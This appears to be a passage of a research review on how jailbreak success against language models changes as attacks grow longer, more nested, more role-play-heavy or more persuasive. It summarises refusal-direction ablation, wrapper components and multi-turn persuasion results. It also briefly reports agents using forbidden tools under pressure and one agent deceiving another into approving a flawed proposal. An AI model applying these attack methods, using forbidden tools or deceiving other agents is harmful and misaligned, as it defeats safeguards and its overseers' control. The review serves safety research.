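The researchers use the term "refusal dilution" for a form of attention dilution in which long, harmless reasoning weakens the model's internal signal to refuse. They tested it mainly on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers.

Erasing the model's refusal direction raised the success rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%. These interventions are causal evidence that the direction controls refusal in this model. But they removed or added the whole signal, so they don't show how far it must weaken before the model complies.

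Next, the researchers measured how strongly the signal was present after different amounts of reasoning. They used the projection

R = h · v

where h is the list of activations at the last token and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. A larger R means a stronger refusal signal. They took a single piece of puzzle reasoning 47,000 tokens long and removed text from the middle to make versions of about 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens.

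For harmful requests, the projection fell as the reasoning got longer, most strongly in the later layers, but it changed little for harmless ones. A shorter test on GPT-OSS-20B, with 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, showed the same pattern more weakly. Since the researchers controlled the length and kept the beginning and end of the reasoning, the extra text probably did cause the projection to fall. They didn't report how often the model complied at each of the six lengths, so it is still an inference that this fall leads to harmful answers.

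They measured the projection at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model had begun to reason about the harmful request. Ri and colleagues found that activations leading to refusal and to compliance differ clearly at the start of reasoning, become harder to tell apart in the middle and separate again near the end. A refusal signal that is weak after the puzzle could therefore recover before the model answers.

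### The attention measurements

Third, the researchers measured attention from the last token of the response back to the prompt, and divided the attention on the harmful words by the attention on the puzzle. This ratio fell 17%, from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. They measured the projection over a much wider range of reasoning lengths.

Simple dilution alone would not lower this ratio. Suppose an attention head gives 10% of its attention to the harmful words and 50% to the puzzle, a ratio of 0.2. If extra reasoning halved the attention to everything in the prompt, the shares would become 5% and 25%, and the ratio would still be 0.2. The fall in the ratio means that attention moved from the harmful words towards the puzzle, perhaps because the model was solving it. Unrelated reasoning may therefore draw attention away from the harmful words in a way that the same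 amount of meaningless filler would not.

Finally, the researchers selected the 60 attention heads whose ratio fell most consistently as reasoning grew longer. This selection relies on correlation. Switching off six of these heads weakened the refusal projection more than switching off six random ones, which is causal evidence that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal. But the researchers again measured the projection, not compliance, and switching a head off is a much larger change than modestly shifting its attention.

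Each step is consistent with refusal dilution, but no experiment has tested the whole sequence. A stronger test would restore attention to the harmful words during long reasoning and check whether the model refuses again.

### Early or late loss of refusal

Other studies found that models lose refusal at particular moments rather than throughout the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to estimate how likely the model was to refuse. In several models with weak safety training, the estimate stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

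Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that suppress refusal. Switching off these heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. This result is stronger evidence about behaviour than the head tests on Qwen3-14B, because it is based on the model's answers. The two accounts may apply to different models, because Yin and colleagues saw little or no sudden drop in better-trained ones, including Qwen3 models.

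*First Token Matters* (2026) instead places the loss at the start of reasoning. In a model's final layers, words such as "Okay" become much more likely than words that would begin a refusal. This happened whether the final answer was harmful or safe, so an agreeable opening can't by itself decide the outcome. But Ri and colleagues could predict the outcome from the activations at the first reasoning token. Their classifier scored 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the word itself predicted almost nothing.

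Later reasoning can still affect whether a model refuses, even when the outcome can be predicted early. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) restarted models from successive points in their reasoning and concluded that the reasoning text influences refusal. For its sentence-by-sentence analysis, it chose requests for which different reasoning led to different outcomes. Such requests may be a minority, so both findings can be right: activations at the start may determine the outcome in most cases, and later reasoning may determine it in the doubtful ones. If so, adding more reasoning would change the success rate only to the extent that the test set contains doubtful cases.

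### Reasoning about the request or about something else

What the model reasons about might explain the conflicting results. Reasoning about a request could help the model detect that the request is harmful, while reasoning about a puzzle only adds text that competes for attention.

The best evidence that relevant reasoning helps comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, which tested models with scattered fragments of a harmful aim. The table shows the share of GPT-OSS-120B's replies that didn't fulfil the aim.

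| Context | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments only | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

A model that reasons more should also be better at connecting the fragments, which would tend to produce more harmful answers. The improvement therefore probably comes from better refusal rather than confusion. The reasoning of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B supports this. In contexts of 16,000 tokens, the model failed to recognise the harm and complied in 72.7% of cases at low reasoning effort and 13.0% at high effort. These figures come from classifying the reasoning afterwards, so they don't prove that better recognition caused the extra refusals.

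More reasoning effort doesn't strengthen refusal if the attack controls the reasoning. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested three attacks on OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, including one designed to exploit the reasoning process. That attack and one other succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high effort. These rates could not have risen much, but they had plenty of room to fall as effort increased, and they didn't fall.

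However, the subject of the reasoning can't fully explain whether longer reasoning strengthens or weakens refusal. The s1-32B pilot used no puzzle, so the model was presumably reasoning about the harmful request, yet its compliance rose from 27% to 80%. Three of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested also complied more when they reasoned more, with no unrelated task to distract them.

How well a model already refuses may be the other part of the explanation. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust, and argues that it helps most when an attack resembles the model's training data. This fits the results from Ri and colleagues. GPT-OSS-20B, the only model that complied less as it reasoned more, also had the lowest compliance at its natural reasoning length (26.5%, compared with 47.3% to 86.9% for the other three).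 Four models are too few to establish the pattern, but reasoning plausibly helps a model apply a rule only if it has learned the rule well.

None of these studies compared relevant and unrelated reasoning of the same length on the same requests. If length alone weakens refusal, both kinds of reasoning should produce the same curve. If the topic of the reasoning matters, unrelated reasoning should produce more harmful answers at each length, and the gap should be widest in models that refuse reliably when they reason about the request.

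## Role-play: added components, nested stories and overlong prompts

Role-play states the harmful request openly and surrounds it with a story, called the wrapper, in which answering seems appropriate. Like filler, the wrapper makes the prompt longer, but it also gives the model a character, a situation and instructions for how to reply.

An attacker can enlarge a wrapper by adding components, such as a character or a set of rules, by nesting stories so that the characters tell stories of their own, or by writing more text without changing the structure. These are separate doses, and their curves may have very different shapes.

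### Three components in eight combinations

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran the most careful test of added components in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four wrappers and divided each into a persona, which tells the model who it is, a scenario, which makes the request part of a story, and a suffix, which gives the task and the rules for the reply. They sent each request with all eight combinations of these components, from none to all three.

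The test ran 457 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in the same form. A model judge sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and "other" replies, such as safe discussion, off-topic text or answers with too little detail to be useful.

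The table gives averages for three of the models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows the share of non-refusals that were harmful answers.

| Components | Harmful | Refused | Other | Harmful share of non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% | 63% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% | 66% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% | 54% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% | 75% |
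| Persona, scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% | 66% |
| Persona, suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% | 85% |
| Scenario, suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 86% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% | 84% |

Each of the twelve ways to add one component to one of these prompts raised the average rate of harmful answers and lowered the refusal rate.

The suffix also affected what the models wrote when they did not refuse. Harmful answers made up 75% to 86% of non-refusals with the suffix, compared with 54% to 66% without it. The persona and scenario together had almost the same refusal rate as the scenario and suffix, but produced fewer harmful answers (50.5% against 65.8%).

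The effect of each component depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. Added to a bare request, the scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by only 5.4 percentage points and the suffix by 12.5. Averaged over all four models, the scenario raised the rate by 38.4 points when the suffix was already present, and the suffix raised it by 53.7 points when the scenario was already present. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points.

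Chowdhury and colleagues measure this dependence as an interaction:

interaction = (scenario and suffix − suffix alone) − (scenario alone − no wrapper)

The interaction between the scenario and the suffix would be zero if the scenario had the same effect with and without the suffix. In the table it is (65.8 − 26.4) − (19.3 − 13.9) = 34 points, and over all four models it is 35. When the persona is also present, the four-model figure is −9.2 points, so the scenario and suffix together then add less than the sum of their separate effects.

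The percentage scale could explain part of this pattern, because a success rate has less room to rise as it nears 100%. Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), have no upper limit. If the scenario and suffix each added a fixed amount of log-odds, the two together would produce harmful answers about 35% of the time. The actual rate was 65.8%, so they seem to reinforce each other. With the persona present, the interaction almost disappears on the log-odds scale, which suggests the negative figure mostly reflects the 100% limit. This check uses averages over three models, and the results could differ for each model.

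The labels are also in doubt because the judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain. If every uncertain or "other" label were wrong in the least favourable direction, the effects of adding the scenario and the suffix would shrink to 9.9 and 17.9 points, and the persona's effect could be negative.

Some of the harmful content may also have come from the wrapper rather than the request. In a later run with two of the wrappers, the judge labelled 32% to 43% of replies to harmless requests as harmful when the scenario and suffix were present. The models may have produced harmful material that the story suggested, or the judge may have mistaken defensive advice for harmful content. Chowdhury and colleagues could not tell which.

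A larger model resisted better, at least with the one wrapper tested on it. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 34.2% of AdvBench requests with the complete wrapper and 2.5% without it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so for 82.2% with the same wrapper, although the two tests used different samples and settings. Reasoning before answering made little difference to Qwen3-14B, whose rate of harmful answers fell from 97.4% to 91.1% on AdvBench and stayed at about 88% on HarmBench.

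### Why the number of components is a poor dose

The shape of the dose-response curve depends on the order in which someone adds components to a wrapper. A study that used the number of components as its dose and averaged over the combinations of each size would not show this. Its rate of harmful answers would rise at every step, from 13.9% to 21.1%, 55.7% and 80.2%.

Adding the suffix, then the scenario, then the persona gives 13.9%, 26.4%, 65.8% and 80.2%, and the curve is flattening by the end. Adding them in the reverse order produces the same final prompt, but the figures are 13.9%, 17.7%, 50.5% and 80.2%, with almost no sign of flattening. We can say that one dose is larger than another when we count layers of encoding or tokens of filler, but we can't rank a prompt with a persona against a prompt with a suffix in this way.

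In individual models, the order may even determine whether there is a peak. Chowdhury and colleagues reported how each model responded to two of the wrappers before they changed its internals. The table shows how adding the persona to the scenario and suffix changed harmful answers to 258 AdvBench requests.

| Model | First wrapper | Second wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% → 89.9% | 71.7% → 82.2% |
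| Gemma-2-9B | 65.9% → 79.5% | 82.9% → 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.3% → 86.8% | 92.6% → 88.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.0% → 82.6% | 96.9% → 90.7% |

Adding the persona lowered harmful answers in five of the eight cases. By the unpaired formula, three of the drops are too large to attribute to chance: both of Qwen3-14B's (z = −4.6 and −2.9) and Qwen2.5-7B's with the first wrapper (z = −4.5). The curve for these models peaks at two components when the persona is added last. With the persona added first, the curve probably ends in a rise even though the final prompt is the same, because adding the scenario or suffix last raised harmful answers by almost 30 points on average.

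These falls came from a rise in "other" replies, not in refusals. The share of "other" replies rose from about 5% to 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and from about 3% to 13% for Qwen3-14B. The paper's bounds on labelling error imply that, averaged over the two wrappers, both models refused about 1% of requests or fewer, with or without the persona. This fits the two-factor model, because the refusal rate could hardly fall further but the answers could still get worse.

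The scoring may also explain part of the fall. The judge scored only the first 256 tokens of each reply, so a persona that led the model to write a longer introduction would have lowered the score. In the main experiment, Qwen3-14B could write up to 512 tokens and a different judge scored the replies. The model gave harmful answers to an average of 97.3% of AdvBench requests across the four complete wrappers. The Qwen results therefore suggest a peak but don't establish one.

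### One persona, different attacks

A persona's effect also depends on which jailbreak accompanies it. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared attack prompts for 50 AdvBench requests, then varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message. Five system prompts each gave the model a different personality, and none was designed to affect safety.

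No harmful request succeeded under any persona without an attack, but personas could greatly change how often an attack succeeded. On Llama-2-7B, one persona raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, changed a second attack's rate by 4 points and left a third's unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, the least favourable persona lowered one attack's success rate from 54% to 2%.

These are the extremes of many comparisons, but changes of more than 50 points are far too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 requests. The falls are less surprising than the rises, because the attack prompts had been optimised against the model's default state and almost any change to that state might make them less effective. Yet in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona made the attack more successful.

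The meaning of the persona seems to matter more than its exact wording. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each of the five personas ten times, and tested the new versions with one attack on Llama-2-13B. The personas' average success rates fell in the same order as with the original wordings. So a persona can have a fairly stable effect on one model under one attack, but we can't assign it a single strength that holds across models and attacks.

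### The model still registers harm

Wrappers could work by hiding the harm in a request from the model, or by stopping the model from acting on the harm it detects. To distinguish these, Chowdhury and colleagues compared activations on harmful requests and their harmless partners, much as earlier work had done to find the refusal direction. They measured the average difference, which they call the harmful–benign contrast, both in the request itself and in the short run of formatting tokens just before the model's answer.

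They then calculated how much of the contrast survived when they added a wrapper:

retention = (δ · r) / (r · r)

Here r is the contrast without the wrapper and δ is the contrast with it. A value of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before in its original direction, and a value of 0 means none of it remains in that direction. The table gives the range across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, measured on AdvBench in the last quarter of each model's layers. It includes only requests that the model refused without a wrapper.

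| Where measured | Wrapper ended refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Where the answer begins | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

Most of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests survived at the request itself, whether or not the jailbreak worked. Much less survived where the answer begins, and the least survived when the model stopped refusing. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with slightly higher values. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation", meaning that the model still represents the difference, but the difference has less influence by the time the model starts to answer.

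Most of the loss came from the contrast shrinking. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell to 29% of its original size where the answer begins but kept 99% at the request. Its direction also changed, but across models and wrappers the change in size was more consistently linked to whether refusal disappeared.

These models process text from left to right, which partly guarantees that the contrast survives at the request. A suffix placed after the request can't alter the activations on the request itself, so only the persona and the first part of the scenario could have weakened the contrast there. The comparison between lost and kept refusals in the bottom row of the table doesn't have this problem, since it uses the same position in both cases.

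Even so, the wrapper removed about 70% of the contrast from requests that the model refused. So a weaker contrast alone doesn't stop the model from refusing. The contrast may have to fall below a threshold, or something else may determine whether the model refuses.

The result agrees with *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), in which Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported separate directions for harm and refusal. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, that work found the harm direction at the words of the instruction and the refusal direction at the tokens after it. The role-play experiments also compare particular components, and they suggest that a wrapper can work without making a request look harmless. Heavy obfuscation is different because the model may not recover the request at all.

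Park and colleagues found a related pattern with their personas. They trained a classifier on activations just before the answer to separate successful attacks from failures. Across six system prompts, a persona's average position along the resulting axis had a correlation of 0.94 with its success rate. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same outcomes had shaped the axis. On a separate set of everyday role prompts, the correlation was 0.61.

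### Putting refusal back

Correlations can't show that the weakened contrast causes harmful answers, so Chowdhury and colleagues also changed the contrast directly. They added its missing part back to the activations where the answer begins, without changing the wrapped prompt, and called this a repair. At the best settings, Llama-3.1-8B refused 100% of AdvBench requests with every wrapper, Gemma-2-9B refused 92% to 100%, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 71% to 100%.

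In the reverse test, removing the contrast from prompts with no wrapper stopped the models from refusing up to 96.8% of requests. Together the two tests show that activations at this point can control refusal, but the effect varies. In Qwen3-14B, repair raised refusal on AdvBench by 99 to 100 points with two of the wrappers but by only 0.2 points with another.

The results probably overstate how well repair works. Chowdhury and colleagues built each correction from the same requests they tested it on, and reported the strongest of many settings. They applied repair only to harmful requests, so these tests can't show whether it would make the model refuse harmless ones.

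A second set of tests used new requests and their harmless counterparts. This time the researchers shifted the activations towards their average for prompts without one component, to mimic its absence. When the prompt had no persona, undoing the scenario this way reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, and undoing the suffix reduced them by 11 to 35 points.

Undoing the scenario with the same shifts also raised refusal of harmless requests in some models, by 33.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 87.4 points in Gemma-2-9B. An intervention that makes a model refuse nearly everything will reduce harmful answers, but it doesn't restore the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

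However, refusals were sometimes more useful to the user than the replies they replaced. With one wrapper, 82% of Gemma-2-9B's replies to harmless requests before the edit were incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant, and only 9% were useful. After the edit, the model refused all the requests, but 43% of its replies were useful because many refusals included safe suggestions. The wrapper had evidently made the model worse at answering as well as at refusing.

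A narrower intervention in Llama-3.1-8B was more selective. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with the outputs those heads produced when the scenario was absent. The rate of harmful answers on 258 requests fell by 56 points, while the refusal rate on harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. Replacing the outputs of three randomly chosen heads had much less effect, unless the group included one of the important heads.

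The reverse substitution had a smaller effect. Replacing the same heads' outputs on a prompt without the scenario with their outputs on a prompt with it raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. These heads therefore account for only part of the scenario's effect.

The scenario had the opposite effect in other parts of the same model. At one layer, replacing a module's output with its scenario-free version raised harmful answers by 30.5 points, so the scenario's effect on that module normally favours refusal. A single prompt component can thus strengthen and weaken refusal at once, and its net effect depends on which influence is stronger. This may help explain why the same persona raises harmful answers in one prompt and lowers them in another, though nobody has traced a specific reversal to this cause.

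### Stories inside stories

Nesting depth is closer to a true dose, because a four-layer story is clearly deeper than a three-layer one. In *DeepInception*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked models to build the nested stories themselves. They could therefore request more layers without making the prompt much longer, although the reply would grow.

Between one and five layers, more nesting generally produced more harmful answers. But when a prompt called for too many layers, some models drifted from the original aim. Li and colleagues illustrated this with sample conversations but did not measure how often it happened. This drift could explain why a curve might fall, but the samples don't show at what depth.

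In the same experiments, combining a fictional setting with several nested layers produced more harmful answers from Llama-2 than either did alone. Adding characters to the story helped only some of the time. Increasing one part of a story therefore does not always make a jailbreak stronger, even before the model becomes confused.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feint and Attack*, extended the range to ten layers on Llama-2-7B. Success rose sharply from one layer to three, levelled off and eventually declined. This flat-topped inverted U is the clearest early evidence that success peaks at an intermediate nesting depth. They suggest that too many layers add noise and redundancy, which obscure the request.

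Part of the rise with depth may come from how the researchers selected their prompts. Another language model wrote the nested tasks, and the researchers kept those that drew the target model's attention away from sensitive words and spread it across the prompt. Deeper prompts therefore went through more rounds of selection as well as having more nesting.

The attack also retried after a failure. In a separate test without retries, success on Llama-2-7B dropped from 97.5% to 43.9%. If the nesting test also allowed retries, they would have flattened the curve, making a substantial decline look slight. For example, suppose the chance of success on one try fell from 44% to 30%. With six independent tries, overall success would fall only from 97% to 88%.

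Pu and colleagues attribute the rising side of the nesting curve to attention dilution. They compared five existing jailbreaks on two Llama-2 models and measured the share of attention that went to the verbs and nouns in the request. That share averaged 0.0053 for the most successful attack, which had a 76% success rate, and 0.0094 for the least successful, which had a 14% success rate. But the comparison has only five points, and the attacks differ in many other ways. It also doesn't follow one attack as its nesting depth increases, so it can't show that lost attention causes either side of the curve.

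If models fail at high depth because they can no longer follow the nested story, a stronger model should handle more layers, and attack success should peak at a greater depth, as happened with layered encodings. It is equally possible that very deep nesting looks suspicious and models start refusing again. Counting refusals and off-topic replies separately at each depth would distinguish these explanations.

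### More text in a contest

Length is the easiest of the three doses to measure but the hardest to interpret, because a longer wrapper usually also changes the prompt in other ways. It might add another rule, a more vivid setting or a repeated instruction. In the experiment with eight combinations, the components were not padded to the same length, so the results can't separate the effect of each component's content from the effect of the added words.

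*Non-Monotonicity and Catastrophic Risk of Prompt Interventions in Adversarial LLM Control* (2026) examined what happened when participants in a red-teaming contest lengthened their own prompts. The 247 participants wrote prompts to attack or defend a model. Across 29,084 matches, the analysis found more than 1,000 cases where a participant had added text to an existing prompt.

The median change in score after adding text was zero, but results varied widely. Between 11% and 17% of expansions led to a severe collapse in score, and the worst lost more than half of the available score.

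Moderate expansions weakened attacks less than small ones did, and very large expansions weakened them most. Flipped over, this curve resembles an inverted U, but it measures how much the attacks were weakened rather than how often they succeeded, so it doesn't show that moderate expansions made attacks more effective than the original prompt.

The dose here is also the amount of text added, not the total length. An extra 200 words could double a short prompt or barely lengthen a long one. For defences, prompts that started at medium length had the worst results when expanded.

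Participants chose when to expand their prompts and what to add, so cause and effect are hard to separate. They might have completely rewritten prompts that were failing but added only a sentence to those that were doing well. Large expansions would then be associated with poor results even if length did no harm. A prompt that had a lucky run would also tend to score lower next time, even if nobody changed it.

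The contest evidence nevertheless fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell with longer jailbreaks, and Kim and colleagues' finding that refusal returned when filler followed a role-play instruction. Either effect could make an overlong role-play prompt fail. An experiment could separate the effect of length from that of distance by padding one wrapper with neutral text while keeping its components and their distance from the request fixed.

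## Persuasion: different techniques, repeated turns and the missing intensity curve

Persuasive prompts give the model a reason to comply, such as an expert's approval or the user's distress. The request usually stays in plain language, so a stronger appeal shouldn't make the request much harder to understand. If success fell at high doses of persuasion, the most likely reason would be that the model had started refusing again.

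A persuasion dose could mean the strength of one appeal, the number of appeals combined, or the number of conversational turns. Only varying the strength of one appeal changes a single factor. Combining appeals raises the same problem as combining role-play components, because an appeal to authority and an appeal to pity have no natural order. Each extra turn lengthens the conversation and gives the attacker another chance to succeed.

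### Techniques without an order

Most studies compare techniques instead. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew on social science research to list 40 persuasion techniques, grouped into 13 strategies. They had a language model rewrite each of 42 harmful requests 20 times with each technique, and sent the resulting 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5, which had refused all 42 requests in plain form. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of harm, while threats were generally less effective.

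These results can't form a dose-response curve, because a threat is a different kind of appeal from a logical argument, not a larger amount of the same one. In a second test, Zeng and colleagues went through all 40 techniques up to ten times and succeeded on at least 92% of 50 requests to Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each attempt used one technique in a new conversation, so the high rate comes from many separate tries, not from appeals that reinforced each other. Zeng and colleagues left combined appeals and longer conversations to later research.

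Differences between techniques may also be small. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressured 19 models, acting as doctors, to provide care that medical guidelines advise against. No tactic had a statistically significant effect on the odds of a model giving in. Differences between models accounted for about 64% of the remaining variation.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one AI agent could get another to approve a flawed proposal. Approval rose by 31 percentage points when the researchers told the first agent to deceive, 19 when they told it to persuade and 6 when they told it to coerce. Part of each increase came from the chance to try again after a rejection, which agents in the baseline runs did not have. Overt pressure, in the form of coercion, was therefore the weakest of the three, but on average it didn't make approval less likely.

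### Persuasion present or absent

The best-controlled experiments use matched pairs of prompts. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and prompt type, 28,000 in all.

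Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones. The table shows the change for each principle.

| Principle | Insult | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100.0% | 0.7% → 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% |
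| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% |

Compliance with the same drug request was 0.7% with one control prompt and 99.9% with another, although neither was meant to persuade. Incidental wording can therefore matter as much as the persuasive appeal. If an experiment used only one wording at each strength of persuasion, these differences could easily create or hide a peak in the curve.

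Some controls contained a weaker form of the appeal. The authority control mentioned an endorsement from someone with no relevant knowledge, and the reciprocity control mentioned a smaller favour. These pairs are closer to a low dose and a high dose than to absence and presence, but two doses are too few to show a peak.

In a larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. Across 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The researchers had chosen substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, so the rate could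 move in either direction.

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) also found that persuasive prompts succeeded more often than the original requests on every model it tested. All these results support a rise in success from little or no persuasion to some, but none of the studies tested a series of persuasion strengths.

### Success by turn

Conversations do provide an ordered series. In August 2026, Feng, Wu and colleagues published results in *PsychJail* for an attacking model they had trained to persuade other models over five turns. They tested it on four open models with 543 harmful requests each. The table shows the share of requests that had succeeded by each turn. The last column combines the final success rates on three test sets.

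| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.3% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% |

At least two-thirds of each model's successes came on the first turn. The fourth and fifth turns together added only 11 successes in 2,172 conversations. Feng and colleagues had trained the attacking model with a reward for succeeding early, which partly explains why so many successes came early.

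These curves level off, but they could not have fallen. If h₁ is the chance of success on turn 1, and each later h is the chance of success on that turn when every earlier turn has failed, then the cumulative success rate after k turns is

C(k) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_k)

Each new factor lies between 0 and 1, so the product cannot grow and C(k) cannot fall. Even if further persuasion made the model refuse everything, C(k) would just level off.

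The success rate on each new turn can fall, but that is also hard to interpret, because the easiest requests succeed first and leave a harder set behind. On Llama-3.1-8B, 67% of requests succeeded on the first turn, 34% of the remaining requests on the second and 7% of those still left on the third. Suppose half the requests have a 90% chance of succeeding on each turn and the other half have a 5% chance. The success rate among the remaining requests would drop from 47.5% to 13% and then 6%, even though no request had become harder.

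Feng and colleagues studied which technique came immediately before the first success. The attacking model kept sending messages after the other model had given a harmful answer, so averages over whole conversations would mostly describe those later turns, which provide little evidence about persuasion.

A cumulative count can also miss later reversals. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), models pressed one another to write essays against scientific or historical consensus, such as denials of climate change. Of the 540 conversations, 6% had produced such an essay by the first turn, 22% by the second and 26% by the third, and the last two turns added about two percentage points. Some models wrote the essay on the second or third turn but had retracted or softened it by the fifth. These conversations still count as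 successes in the cumulative curve, but a separate count for each turn might have fallen.

In this study too, the number of turns wasn't a clean measure of the dose of persuasion, because the attacking models made new arguments on each turn and had instructions to move the request into fiction after early refusals.

### Stronger persuaders and rising pressure

Nogueira and colleagues also varied the attacking model, which indirectly varies the strength of persuasion. Three Qwen3.5 models with 4, 35 and 397 billion parameters got the same target to write essays in 27%, 27% and 28% of conversations, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 40%. For flat-earth essays, success fell from 10 out of 10 conversations with the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 7 out of 10 with the largest, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. A more capable model may also use different arguments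 rather than stronger versions of the same ones.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scale of pressure. It gave AI agents a task, a safe tool that always failed and a forbidden tool that would complete the task. The agents then received up to 12 messages from increasingly senior people, with increasing pressure about, for example, deadlines or financial losses. By the highest level of pressure, the agents had used the forbidden tool in an average of 46.9% of scenarios.

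However, each run ended as soon as the agent used the forbidden tool, and the score was cumulative, so the measured rate could not fall as pressure rose. Agents at higher levels had also seen all the earlier messages and had more time to become stuck on the failing tool. Starting a new run at each level would separate the strength of the pressure from its duration. Even then, the experiment would show how agents behave when a task is urgent, not how they respond to arguments for answering a harmful request.

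Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran an early test in which they stacked stock sentences, but it used only harmless questions, so it doesn't fill the gap. None of these experiments can establish or rule out an inverted U for persuasion.

### When an appeal backfires

Some appeals do lower compliance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tests the technique of making a large request, waiting for a refusal and then asking for something smaller. Jordan tried it on nine commercial models, with 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Claude Opus 5 granted the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Compliance rose significantly on four models, fell significantly on three and hardly changed on two.

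Asking one harmless question beforehand, without any pressure, lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. A study that uses turns as its dose therefore needs a comparison with neutral conversations of the same length. Jordan's main requests were also mild. On requests from standard test sets that models had refused, the technique did not significantly raise any model's compliance.

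In people, the same technique can backfire when the first request is excessive. Jordan cites experiments from the 1970s in which such requests lowered compliance below that of a control group. These results are a reason to test language models for a peak, but models already respond differently from people in other ways.

Emotional appeals can make models less likely to help with harmless requests. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a statement of distress to requests and left the rest unchanged. The share of harmless requests that got no useful answer rose from 5.7% to 22.9% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 18.2% to 21.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, which could be chance. Harmful requests almost never succeeded with or without the statement, so the test couldn't show whether adding it also made them less likely to succeed.

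### What could cause each side of a curve

Competing objectives is a plausible explanation for the rising side of the curve. A persuasive prompt leaves the harmful request visible but gives the model more reason to help, so its tendency to comply could outweigh its tendency to refuse. Commitment, which first gets the model to agree to an easier request, raised compliance from 47% to 83% in the 2026 experiment by Meincke and colleagues. Distribution shift could also contribute if safety training included few persuasive requests.

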